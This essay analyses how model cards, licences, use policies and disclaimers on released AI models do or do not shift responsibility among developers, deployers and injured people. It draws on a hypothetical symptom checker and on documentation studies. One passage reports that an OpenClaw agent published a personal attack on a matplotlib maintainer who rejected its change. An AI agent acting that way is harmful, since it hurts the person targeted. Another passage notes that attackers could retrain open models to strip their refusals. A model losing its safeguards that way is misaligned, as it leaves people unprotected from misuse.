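# Usage caveats on released AI models and who is held responsible

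## What usage caveats say and what kinds of responsibility they might move

A usage caveat is a statement released with an AI model that limits the model's use, warns about that use or disclaims responsibility for it. Some caveats appear in a model card, the developer's description of the model's purpose, performance and limits. Others appear in the licence or in an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids. Caveats matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer gives up most other ways of influencing what people do with them.

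Several organisations usually stand between that developer and a person the model harms. The upstream developer trains and releases the model. A host, such as Hugging Face, stores the files and offers them for download. A downstream developer modifies the model, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples), or builds it into a product. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses the finished system in its own work. The person affected may never learn which model the system ran on. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and a popular model is distributed through many channels at once. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page lists twelve partners that host or distribute its Llama models, "and many others". According to the page, hosts may also impose their own terms.

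A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the model. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the two open-weight models to remove their refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Meta tells Llama users that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless they send them to Meta or publish them.

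Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They observed that people had discovered systematic errors in commercial systems only after the products were in use. Face recognition, for example, failed more often on darker-skinned women. They recommended that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, in nine sections running from basic details to "Caveats and Recommendations". Under intended use, they asked developers to list out-of-scope uses, an idea "inspired by warning labels on food and toys". Their sample card for a smile detector lists inferring emotions as out of scope. They intended the cards for engineers and regulators, and also for people affected by a model's decisions, who might use them to pursue remedies. They acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the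 integrity of whoever writes it, and they wanted outside audits as well. Hugging Face, where Mitchell later worked, built cards into its platform and published an updated template in its 2022 *Model Card Guidebook*.

### Five kinds of caveat

The mildest caveat is a notice of limitations, in which a developer reports what a model does badly or what nobody has tested. Meta includes a typical one in its card for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026. Meta warns that the model "may produce inaccurate, biased, or objectionable responses" and that testing could not cover every scenario, according to the copy of the card on the *Muse Glimmer 30B* page of Unsloth, a company that redistributes the model. These notices are meant to inform, but some do so much better than others. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight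 Foundation Models*, criticize broad warnings that name no observed failure and no test that would reproduce one. The Muse Glimmer card also includes a more useful notice, that the model processes video as individual frames. Someone building a video tool can act on that, but it is hard to see how anyone could act on a general warning that a language model may be inaccurate.

An out-of-scope statement names a use for which the developer says it did not make or test the model, whereas a notice of limitations describes the model itself. The broadest example is probably in OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, which puts "Any deployed use case of the model" out of scope, commercial or not. OpenAI's reason was that CLIP's performance varied with the categories a user asked it to choose between, so each task needed its own testing. It ruled surveillance and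 facial recognition out of scope however well the model performed, because the norms and checks that would make those uses fair did not yet exist. This judgement about the use itself comes close to a prohibition, but it is still only advice. Hugging Face counted about 6.4 million downloads of one version of CLIP in a single month, though that figure does not show how many were used in products.

A developer can call a use out of scope while expecting it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes models for checking content against a written policy. OpenAI did not intend them for chatting with the public but recognised that people could use open models that way, so it measured their safety in chat and published the results.

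A use restriction prohibits certain uses of a model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with a promise by the user ("You agree you will not use, or allow others to use") and then lists the prohibited uses, including the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", such as medicine. Such a policy can stand alone on a website or form part of the licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes compliance with the policy a condition of using the model. Licences that do this are called behavioural-use licences, and whether a restriction is legally binding depends partly on whether the licence includes it.

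The exact wording of a restriction matters more than its general subject. Tencent's licence for its image model HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) prohibits "high-stakes automated decisions" in fields that affect a person's safety, rights or wellbeing, such as medicine. It also prohibits unlicensed professional practice, in nearly the same words as Meta. On an ordinary reading, a hospital whose licensed doctors consult a model breaks neither rule. A hospital that lets the model alone decide who gets a bed would break the rule on automated decisions but might not break the rule on unlicensed practice.

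In a liability disclaimer, the supplier refuses to promise quality or to pay for harm. Tencent's licence does both. It provides the model "as is", without any warranty of fitness for a purpose, and it excludes damages "under any theory of liability, whether in contract, tort, negligence, products liability, or otherwise". Tort is the law of civil wrongs, under which injured people sue for compensation. Both clauses apply only as far as the law permits, so the licence text alone doesn't settle how much they protect Tencent. The licence also goes further than a disclaimer by including an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover Tencent's losses if a third party brings a claim over the user's use or distribution of the model.

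Finally, a developer can exclude a market or territory. Tencent's licence does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta withholds rights in the multimodal Llama 4 models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Neither text gives a reason, but the developers probably want to stay outside the law of the excluded places. Tencent's exclusion depends on where the model is used, so nobody is licensed to run it in Paris, or even to use its output there. Meta's depends on who the licensee is. An American company may build a product on the multimodal models and sell it in Paris, as Meta confirms, and the Parisian customer may use it, but a Parisian company may not build the same product.

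### Five kinds of responsibility

Most releases combine several of these caveats, and some also name a responsible party. In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta states that it does not intend the model for people under 18, and that where a system might reach them anyway, "deployers are responsible" for assessing and mitigating the risks. The sentence does not specify what sort of responsibility the deployer takes on, and it could mean at least five things.

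Responsibility could mean moral blame, the judgement that someone acted wrongly or carelessly. Blame depends on what a person knew, what they should have foreseen and what else they could have done. People cannot transfer it by signing an agreement, but a warning can affect it by changing what the people downstream knew and by revealing what the developer knew when it wrote the warning.

Responsibility could mean the practical duty to test and monitor, which is the work needed to prevent harm. Developers openly pass this work on. OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss card that some businesses will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page recommends deploying the model only as part of a larger system, with whatever guardrails the use requires. This makes sense, since only the people building a product know what it is for.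 But passing the work on does not guarantee that anyone will do it, or that whoever does will have the skill and information to do it well.

A contractual duty is one that a party owes another because the two agreed to it. Tencent's licence is meant to create a chain of such duties. Anyone who passes the model on must include the use restrictions in their own agreements as an enforceable term and notify the next user of them. If everyone does this, each party owes compliance to the one before it, but these agreements alone don't create a duty to anyone outside the chain.

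Civil liability to injured people is the obligation to compensate somebody for harm, and it can arise between parties who never made any agreement. Courts decide it under the law of negligence or defective products. Regulatory duty is owed to the state, and an authority can enforce it before anyone has been hurt. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many distinct tasks and be used in many systems) to give documentation to the companies that build on them. Chae and colleagues note that models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from this requirement, unless they are powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk.

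Chae and colleagues sort caveats by document. Model cards provide information, acceptable use policies set norms, and licences create legal obligations. They conclude that cards alone cannot "allocate responsibility between upstream and downstream actors". This seems right for contractual duty, because a card that nobody agreed to contains no promise. It is less obvious for the other four kinds of responsibility, none of which rests on agreement. A court might treat a card as evidence of what a developer foresaw, or of what a start-up had the chance to read. Chae and colleagues expressly leave liability law aside, so their conclusion does not settle the point.

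### Shifting and sharing

Responsibility shifts when the person or organisation that must act, pay or answer changes. Acting means doing the testing, monitoring or repair, paying means bearing the cost of harm, and answering means facing the judgement of a court, an authority or the public. A caveat has shifted responsibility if, in the same events without it, somebody would have had more to do, pay or answer for and somebody else would have had less.

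Sharing responsibility is different from shifting it, because one party can become responsible without relieving the other. A downstream developer that ignores a clear warning may well be at fault, but that doesn't clear the upstream developer, though people often infer that it does. Similarly, when two drivers collide, one may have run a red light even if the other was speeding. A caveat that gives the downstream developer a new duty and leaves the upstream developer's duties unchanged adds responsibility without shifting any.

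Whoever pays the victim may not bear the cost in the end. Suppose a court awards an injured person $200,000 and orders the upstream developer to pay $50,000 of it. If the downstream developer signed a valid indemnity, the upstream developer can recover the $50,000 from that company. This shifts the cost between the two companies without changing the injured person's claim. If the downstream developer is bankrupt, the indemnity is worthless and the upstream developer bears the cost. But if a disclaimer defeated the claim against the upstream developer and nobody else could pay, the injured person would bear the $50,000 loss.

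### The symptom checker

A hypothetical case makes these distinctions easier to apply. An upstream developer publishes an open-weight language model on a model-hosting site and states in its model card that the model is not for medical advice. A start-up downloads the model, fine-tunes it on records of medical consultations and sells the result as a symptom checker. A clinic puts the checker on its website to sort patients by urgency. One evening, a patient reports chest pain and the checker recommends rest. The patient waits until morning and suffers lasting heart damage that prompt treatment would have prevented.

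The nearest real counterpart to the card in this story is OpenAI's model card for the gpt-oss models. OpenAI tested both models on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, and reported that the larger one nearly matched o3, then among its best closed models. It suggested that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where privacy and cost are constraints, and hoped the release would make "health intelligence" more widely accessible. The same paragraph ends by saying that the models are no substitute for a doctor and that OpenAI does not intend them for "the diagnosis or treatment of disease". A start-up could reasonably find both encouragement and a warning in this paragraph, but the scores would be more informative. On the hard subset of HealthBench, at the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 30.0 and the smaller one, which runs on a machine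 with 16 gigabytes of memory, scored 10.8.

In the invented case, how much blame the start-up deserves depends partly on whether it read the card, and the developer's share depends on how likely it thought a medical product was. The practical work of checking the model's advice depends on who has access at each stage. The developer could have tested the original model's medical answers before release. Only the start-up could test the fine-tuned version before selling it, and the clinic is best placed to notice bad advice once patients are using the checker. The licence is a contract between the developer and the start-up, and the sale is a contract between the start-up and the clinic. The card rules out medical advice, but the start-up has broken a promise only if the licence does too. A regulator might have duties to enforce against any of the three companies, depending on where they operate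 and what each has told its customers the product is for. The patient, who took no part in the licence or the sale and has never seen the card, may have a claim against all three.

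## The argument that a warning passes responsibility to the user

Suppose the patient blames the company that trained the model, and the company points to its model card. It told everyone that the model was not for medical advice, and the start-up built a medical product anyway. This defence is an intuitive one. Stated in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The upstream developer stated the model's limits.
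2. The downstream developer received the statement.
3. The downstream developer could understand the statement and act on it.
4. The downstream developer freely chose to do otherwise.
5. Whoever knowingly departs from a warning answers for the result.
6. Therefore, the upstream developer does not answer for the result.

Here, to "answer for" a result means to deserve moral blame for it. Legal liability is left out because it follows its own rules. The first four premises are factual claims that are true of some releases and false of others, while the fifth is a moral principle.

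### What a warning has to achieve

A vague warning may not state the model's limits at all. For example, the developer might find in testing that its model recommended rest in response to twelve of a hundred descriptions of heart attacks. If the developer then told users only that outputs may be inaccurate, it would be withholding the information they most needed.

Sometimes the developer has no such fact to disclose. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a business using an AI system may not know its risks. The business's suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' components interact. Fuller disclosure in the model card would help with the first problem but could do little about the other two.

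A company can also receive a warning without the right people seeing it. For example, an engineer might download a model and skim its card, and six months later a sales manager who has never heard of the card might offer the product to clinics. But the argument may not depend on how often developers read cards. A company that sells medical software ought to look up what its supplier has published, so a fair opportunity to read the warning is arguably enough.

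Users may understand a warning and still be unable to act on it. If the card tells users to test the model thoroughly before any medical use, a start-up with no doctors and no diagnosed cases can't do much with that advice. Reed and colleagues observe that the companies adapting a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, although they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed a student who was building software to detect cancer but knew too little about X-ray machines to judge the limitations of his dataset. They concluded that better documentation would not have solved his problem, because he was badly placed to interpret it.

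However, this objection is weaker when a caveat rules out a use, because even a buyer who can't test a model can refrain from selling a medical product. The start-up could have complied with "not for medical advice" by building something else. The clinic was less able to act on the caveat, because it bought a finished product, may never have seen the card and probably couldn't have tested the underlying model even if it had.

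### Choosing to ignore a warning

Commercial pressure can limit a downstream developer's freedom to choose. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be expensive to move to another. If a developer forbids medical use only in the new version of its model, a medical start-up that depends on the old version must pay to move to a different model, keep using the outdated version, or use the new one despite the ban. The choice is hard but usually still free, and nobody forced the start-up to work in medicine.

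The fifth premise resembles the legal maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, "a willing person suffers no wrong." The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tests this idea in *The Significance of Choice* (1986) with a story about a town that must dig up and move hazardous waste. The officials build fences, put up signs, cover the trucks and broadcast warnings to stay indoors. One man never hears about the danger and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings, gets curious and climbs the fence to watch. If both are injured, it seems that she, unlike him, has given up her right to complain.

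Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View and rejects it. In his account, the officials owed the townspeople good conditions for choosing, which included clear warnings and physical protection. The woman has no complaint because she had those conditions, not because she decided to climb the fence. He supports this with the case of a man who heard the warning and forgot it. This man never decided to take a risk, but he can't complain either if the officials did enough to protect and warn him.

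Applied to AI models, this reasoning focuses on what the developer provided rather than on what the start-up did. The town did far more than put up signs, whereas a developer that publishes only a model card has done just the equivalent of putting up signs. Scanlon also argues that we should judge an opportunity to choose partly by what people are likely to do with it, since everyone sometimes chooses badly and may reasonably want some protection against their own mistakes.

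A warning against a model's most obvious use does badly by this standard. Suppose a developer trains a model on clinical notes, gives it a medical name, advertises its scores on medical exams and then tells people not to use it in medicine. Anyone who obeyed the warning would have little reason to download the model, so the developer must expect most users to disregard it. The warning might even attract them. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, discussing Scanlon's story, notes that the town's warning made the woman curious in the first place.

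The argument is weaker if the developer makes money from the use it forbids. Suppose it sells technical support to the start-up while its licence prohibits medical products. The start-up's choice is as free as before, but the developer now knows about the product, could withdraw its help and has a financial reason not to. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which companies take the benefits of AI while disclaiming responsibility for its harms, and lists it among four barriers to accountability that earlier researchers had identified. The objection applies less to a developer that gives its model away and has never heard of the start-up.

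Scanlon's story also differs from the symptom checker in who gets hurt. The woman who climbs the fence injures herself, but when the start-up ignores the card, the patient is harmed. Even if the Forfeiture View were correct, the start-up would lose only its right to complain to the developer about its own losses, and the patient would forfeit nothing because the patient ignored no warning.

A different principle covers harm to third parties. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes and criticises their formula, which applies to someone who intends to exploit the situation the first person created. It is a better fit for a fraudster who downloads a model to deceive people than for a start-up that was careless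 with a product it hoped would work.

### Blame as a fixed sum

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises show at most that the downstream developer is to blame, which leaves open whether anyone else is. Clearing the upstream developer requires the further premise that blame for an outcome is a fixed sum, so that more for one party means less for the others. Some philosophers call this assumption the pie fallacy.

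A landlord who knows that a balcony railing is rotten might hang up a sign telling people not to lean on it instead of repairing it. If a tenant who has read the sign crowds forty guests onto the balcony and one of them falls, the tenant is certainly to blame. But the landlord would have known just as much about the railing, and could have repaired it just as cheaply, if the tenant had been careful and a guest had stumbled against it. If he would be to blame for that accident, the tenant's carelessness can't excuse him here.

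Courts sometimes reason in the same way. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a case in which a suspect used a person as a shield and a police officer fired the fatal shot. The officer's conduct was culpable enough for civil liability in negligence, but in criminal law it did not break the causal link between the suspect and the death.

A second party's actions can still reduce the first party's blame by reducing how much the first contributed to the harm. If the start-up's fine-tuning taught the model to underrate chest pain, the original model contributed less to the patient's injury, and its developer deserves less blame. The developer would also deserve less blame if a corrupted file had caused the error and nobody had been at fault. In both cases, the developer's blame falls because its own contribution was smaller, whether or not someone else is blamed for the rest.

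Blame has no fixed total that the shares must add up to. The fixed-sum assumption probably seems natural because compensation does have a roughly fixed total, so every dollar the start-up pays the patient is a dollar the developer doesn't have to pay.

### Foreseeability and control

If blame is not a fixed sum, it makes sense to judge each company by what harm it could foresee and what it could reasonably have done to prevent it. By this standard, both companies in the symptom-checker case may be to blame. The start-up knew what its product was for, and the developer expected medical use, or it would not have warned against it. Each could also have tested its own version of the model.

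A warning counts in the developer's favour as a precaution, to the extent that anyone could expect it to work. It also shows that the developer foresaw the danger, which makes the lack of other precautions harder to excuse.

Developers of open-weight models control how they release them, though they can rightly reply that they have no control once people have downloaded the files. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) accordingly suggested that policymakers consider how developers release AI systems when allocating responsibility for harms. Control also comes in degrees. One of Widder and Nafus's participants described how his team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds faces in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies them. Others could still train a recognition model themselves,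 but it took more work.

Reed and colleagues propose a similar approach for regulators, who would allocate responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The regulated business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, and a large AI supplier might well welcome that allocation. But the proposal would also bring such suppliers within reach of regulators who now deal mainly with their customers.

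The weakness of this approach is that foreseeability can be too broad a test. The developer of a general-purpose model can foresee that somebody will use it for medicine, law, engineering and fraud. If that were enough, the developer would be to blame for almost everything that went wrong. A fairer test would be whether the developer could foresee this sort of failure in this sort of product, and how likely it was, but reasonable people will disagree about how specific the foresight has to be.

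### The party nearest the use

Defenders of the original argument can build on this difficulty. No developer can test a general-purpose model for every use, whereas the start-up has picked one use and knows who its patients are and what they will do with the advice. Reed and colleagues agree that users understand their own use of an AI system best. If developers had to answer for every product built on their models, they would need to investigate every customer or stop releasing models, and careful users would bear much of the burden. Scanlon makes a related point about ordinary life. People don't want the trouble of supervising one another's choices, or to be supervised themselves, so they often treat a fair chance to avoid a danger as enough and leave the rest to the person choosing.

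This is a good reason to give downstream developers most of the practical work, and in some cases it clears the upstream developer of all responsibility. Suppose an engineering firm uses a general language model to calculate crane loads, after the developer has published the model's error rates in arithmetic and warned against safety calculations. The firm's engineers could easily check the figures by hand, but they don't, and a crane collapses. The developer has probably done enough, because its warning was good and the firm was able to act on it. For the same reason, it would be just as blameless if the engineers had made an honest mistake.

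The symptom checker is a harder case because knowledge is split between the start-up, which knows how the model is used, and the developer, which may know more about how it fails. It is also unclear where passing on responsibility should stop. If responsibility fell on whoever was nearest to the use, the start-up could pass it to the clinic by sending a warning of its own, and the clinic could pass it to patients by putting a notice on its website.

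### How engineers divide responsibility

Widder and Nafus found something like this in practice when they interviewed 27 AI engineers before the release of ChatGPT. The engineers worked on four continents, in eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was the job of someone else in the chain. One, who worked far upstream, compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer makes gun barrels. "I didn't make the gun," he said. Another had assembled a translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used and placed "the final responsibility" with the client who deployed the service. A third, who worked closer to the final use, led a technical team that built virtual-reality software for defence clients. He was glad that program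 managers kept him away from customers.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that engineers can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat harm as something that happens outside their part. Model cards should counteract this by carrying information from one part to the next, but in some teams contractors filled them in as paperwork for internal approval. Widder and Nafus suggest, though they did not measure this, that cards may even appeal to engineers because the matter seems settled once the card exists. They also recruited partly through personal contacts, so their interviews can't show how common this reasoning is among engineers.

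Developers who build on another company's model can also blame its supplier. Nguyen and colleagues reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals. Thirteen had technical backgrounds, seven had legal backgrounds and seven had a mixture of social and technical backgrounds. One machine-learning engineer imagined Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure and thought that AI developers could likewise say, "I am just using someone else's component." Together with the earlier interviews, this suggests that a start-up and its supplier could each sincerely believe that the other should have prevented the harm.

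Nguyen and colleagues classified 24 interview passages as describing accountability gaps between organisations and 13 as describing companies or people deflecting blame. They list disclaimers and terms of service among the ways to deflect blame, but they cite earlier literature for this, so the interviews give little direct evidence about caveats. The original interviewers were also working on a broader project and did not design their questions around these themes.

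Longer supply chains offer more opportunities to pass blame along. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations and other actors connected to the AI industry. They argue that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce a system. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains grew up without much planning, which led participants to assume that they had little responsibility, and that this benefited the more powerful participants.

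Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that in some arrangements nobody can be held to account. Their main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that anyone can run. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular programming library, after the volunteer rejected its proposed change to the code. Nguyen and colleagues count OpenClaw's licence, which disclaims liability, as evidence of blame deflection. This evidence seems weak, because the licence is the standard MIT licence, which developers attach to all kinds of software. The more serious obstacle to accountability was that, for over a week, nobody could find out who was running the agent.

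## Whether caveats are written and read

The start-up can heed a warning only if the developer wrote it and someone at the start-up read it, and even then it may have no effect. Researchers have counted caveats across hundreds of thousands of projects, but they have asked far fewer people how they read model cards and have hardly tested whether reading one affects what people build.

### How many models carry caveats

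Nearly every popular model now has a model card. Chae and colleagues found one for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports cards for 993 of the top 1,000. Cards are less common on the platform as a whole. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of roughly two million models have one, and that the median card is about 240 words long.

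Many of these cards contain few caveats or none. Only 106 of the 500 models in Chae's sample (21.2%) came with an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues counted a policy only if the model's card or licence referred to it, so they left out the usage policy that Alibaba publishes for its Qwen models. Including the Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, would have nearly doubled the figure. Leaving them out seems right, because a developer could read all of a Qwen model's card and licence without learning that the policy existed.

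Chae and colleagues also report safety-specific fields for 376 of the models (75.2%). This figure is probably too high. It appears to come from a search for keywords based on a list of AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency, and some of the keywords are very common. "Capabilities", for example, counts as a sign that a card discusses both cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A card that praised a model's coding capabilities but contained no warnings would therefore count.

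Broader samples give much lower figures. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 projects on Hugging Face that were ready for use in June 2024 and found that only 2.2% documented risks, limitations or biases. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a limitations section in 17.4% of 32,111 model cards from October 2022.

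These percentages don't form a trend, because the researchers counted different things in different samples. Chae and colleagues looked only at the most popular models. Chakraborti and colleagues included a very large number of projects by individuals, and only about one project in twenty had any application built on it. In Liang's data, popular models were much more likely to have a limitations section. Of the 100 most-downloaded models with cards, 39% had one, more than twice the rate for all models with cards. Liang's percentages also leave out models with no card, which made up more than half of the platform at the time, so only about 7% of all models had a limitations section.

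The definition of a caveat matters at least as much. Some training tools automatically create a card from Hugging Face's template, with "More information needed" under the heading "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Chakraborti and colleagues removed such placeholders before counting, which they say is why their figure is so much lower than Liang's. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports similarly poor results from a manual check of 500 cards. Information on bias, risks and limitations was missing from 96% of them, and 99% named no out-of-scope use. The difference from Chae's 75.2% must come partly from the method, since a single word is enough for a match in a keyword search, even if a person would see that the section is empty.

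The caveat that matters most in the symptom-checker case, a statement of out-of-scope uses, seems to be among the rarest. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 80 widely used language-model projects. Developers usually described the technical details well but mentioned misuse and out-of-scope uses only sporadically.

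Cards for the best-known models carry disclaimers more often. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections in the top 100 cards, compared with 11.6% overall. Most cards had no limitations section, so about a third of the top 100 cards, and about 2% of all cards, carried a disclaimer there. A start-up in 2022 was therefore much more likely to get a warning if it built on a well-known model. Some cards for medical models warned that the model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool".

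### Which developers document risks

Download counts are a poor guide to how well a popular model is documented. Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords the model cards contained. The company behind the model was a better predictor, with many of these keywords in Meta's and Google's cards and few in the cards for Qwen models.

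In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular 80% and found that the popular ones had longer cards, with more code examples and links. This does not necessarily contradict Chae's finding, because they measured length and not caveats, and a developer can add hundreds of words of installation instructions without adding a warning. They also compared popular models with obscure ones, whereas every model in Chae's sample was popular.

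Chakraborti and colleagues found that, among 7,092 projects with open training data, those reporting any evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of documenting risks. They also studied 789 models that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking on Hugging Face based on average scores in six tests. Among these models, however, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds that the model's card documented risks, after adjusting for model size, team size and other characteristics.

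Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on raising a single number because that is what leaderboards reward. Developers whose model scores high may also believe that it works well everywhere and needs no further testing. Some may worry that listing risks will drive users away. These explanations are plausible, but the data can't show which is right. The result also depends on few cards, because only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk documentation.

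Chakraborti and colleagues found that models trained on medical or financial data were no more likely than others to have documented risks, even though mistakes in those fields are more dangerous.

Part of the explanation may be that caveats are hard to write. Hugging Face's *User Studies*, published with its 2022 guidebook, reports a survey of eight people, who named the sections on uses and on risks and limitations as the most difficult. A Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed cards for other developers' models, as part of Liang's research, spent only about 40 minutes on each, but finding out how a model fails takes much more work. Individuals, who contributed 88% of the projects in Chakraborti's sample, may lack the time or expertise to do it. Only 15.9% of those projects reported any evaluation.

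Even developers who write good model cards tend to concentrate on what their models do well. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten cards with published AI ethics guidelines and found that the cards covered capability and reliability much more than fairness or users' autonomy. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier researchers had praised, and four of these included an assessment of the risks of using the model. Only two of the other five, which were for models trending in early 2025, included one. These samples are too small to show how common the difference is.

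### What readers look for

Hugging Face also asked its eight respondents, who included a lawyer, two machine-learning engineers and an executive assistant, which parts of a model card they looked at first. The section on bias, risks and limitations came second, but this may partly reflect the survey's design, because the answers closely followed the order in which it listed the sections. When an open question asked what people needed to know, three respondents mentioned the model's task, two its training and two how to use it with code. Bias and limitations apparently came up only once.

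Watching people read is more informative. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) recruited 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. They showed each analyst a standard card for a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and asked them to think aloud while exploring the card. The analysts first wanted to know what the model did, and almost half could not tell from the card. Four thought it sorted text but could not say into what categories. One analyst, who wanted a quick answer, would "lose patience after 30-40 seconds". Readers who can't tell what a model is for are unlikely to get much from caveats about its use.

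Crisan and colleagues concluded that information about unintended uses, ethics and safety was too ambiguous to act on. One analyst agreed that unintended uses were important but wondered how anyone would recognise one. Another pointed out that a reader might take "bias" to mean overfitting, a technical fault in which a model fits its training examples too closely, and miss the point about discrimination. The finding about ambiguity probably applies less to a plain statement such as "not for medical advice". Eighteen of the 20 analysts found a redesigned card easier to understand, and much of the improvement came from simpler language, a clearer layout and visible warnings.

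Crisan and colleagues had already interviewed ten experts, most of them in AI ethics or language processing. All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. One observed that some people read all the documentation in advance, while others turn to it only when they run into a problem. A start-up that waits for a problem might not see the warning until it had built its product or a patient had been hurt.

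For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced engineers who reuse models from Hugging Face. The engineers typically searched for models suited to a task, tried a few and deployed one. Almost all of them paid attention to popularity, because a large number of downloads suggested that other people trusted the model. But popularity is a poor guide to a model's caveats. In 2022, one version of the language model SpanBERT had no model card, even though it was the ninth most-downloaded model on Hugging Face, with 6.9 million downloads a month.

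Eleven of the 12 engineers had come across missing or inconsistent documentation. They mostly lacked technical information, such as details of datasets, training settings and performance. Three raised risks to security or privacy, and only one mentioned that new users find it hard to know what a model should be used for. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an analysis of discussions on Hugging Face, suggests that priorities have not changed much. Users discussed access and licensing, the quality of outputs and the difficulty of getting models to run. They also had trouble with sparse documentation, but mainly because it made the models harder to learn to use. However, people may read a warning without posting about it.

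Jiang's engineers could also protect themselves by testing models on their own tasks. Nine of them had found that a model performed differently from what its developer claimed. Testing can replace some reading, but it reveals a failure only if the test includes cases where the model fails. If the start-up measures average accuracy on routine consultations, it may never discover that the model underrates chest pain, whereas with a specific caveat it would know to test for that.

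These interviews probably make readers seem more diligent than they are. Crisan's analysts received $125 for a 60-minute session and were told to explore the card. Someone with a product to ship has less time and may never open the card. Jiang and colleagues contacted people who had contributed the most models to Hugging Face, who are likely to know far more about documentation than a typical start-up does.

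### Whether cards change what people do

Liang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of cards with an experiment in November 2022. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and gave each a detailed card averaging about 600 words. They published 26 of these cards in one week and 16 in the next. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged. They compared each group's weekly downloads in the three weeks before the change with those in the three weeks after.

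In the second batch, downloads rose by an average of 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, so the holiday doesn't explain the difference very well. The second batch had only 16 models, so chance may have strongly affected the results.

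Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that anyone had heeded a caveat. A detailed card also explains what a model does and how to run it, and either explanation could attract users. Downloads include automatic retrievals by software, as Wu and colleagues note, so the count can rise without anyone looking at the card.

A more basic problem is that heeding a caveat often means not downloading the model. Suppose a new card persuades 10 developers of medical products to look elsewhere, while its clear instructions attract 40 other people. Downloads rise by 30, just as they would if the card attracted 30 people and nobody heeded the warning. Downloads also don't show what happens afterwards. A start-up that downloads the model, reads the caveat and adds a doctor's review raises the count by as much as one that ignores the caveat.

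Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory consumer disclosures, such as privacy notices and nutrition labels, often fail to inform people. They expect model cards to work better because the readers are more sophisticated and technically capable. This may be true of the engineers Jiang interviewed, but it is less convincing for Crisan's analysts, who used machine learning in their jobs and still struggled to work out what a model did. As AI tools make it easier to build products without technical training, more downstream developers will probably resemble the analysts.

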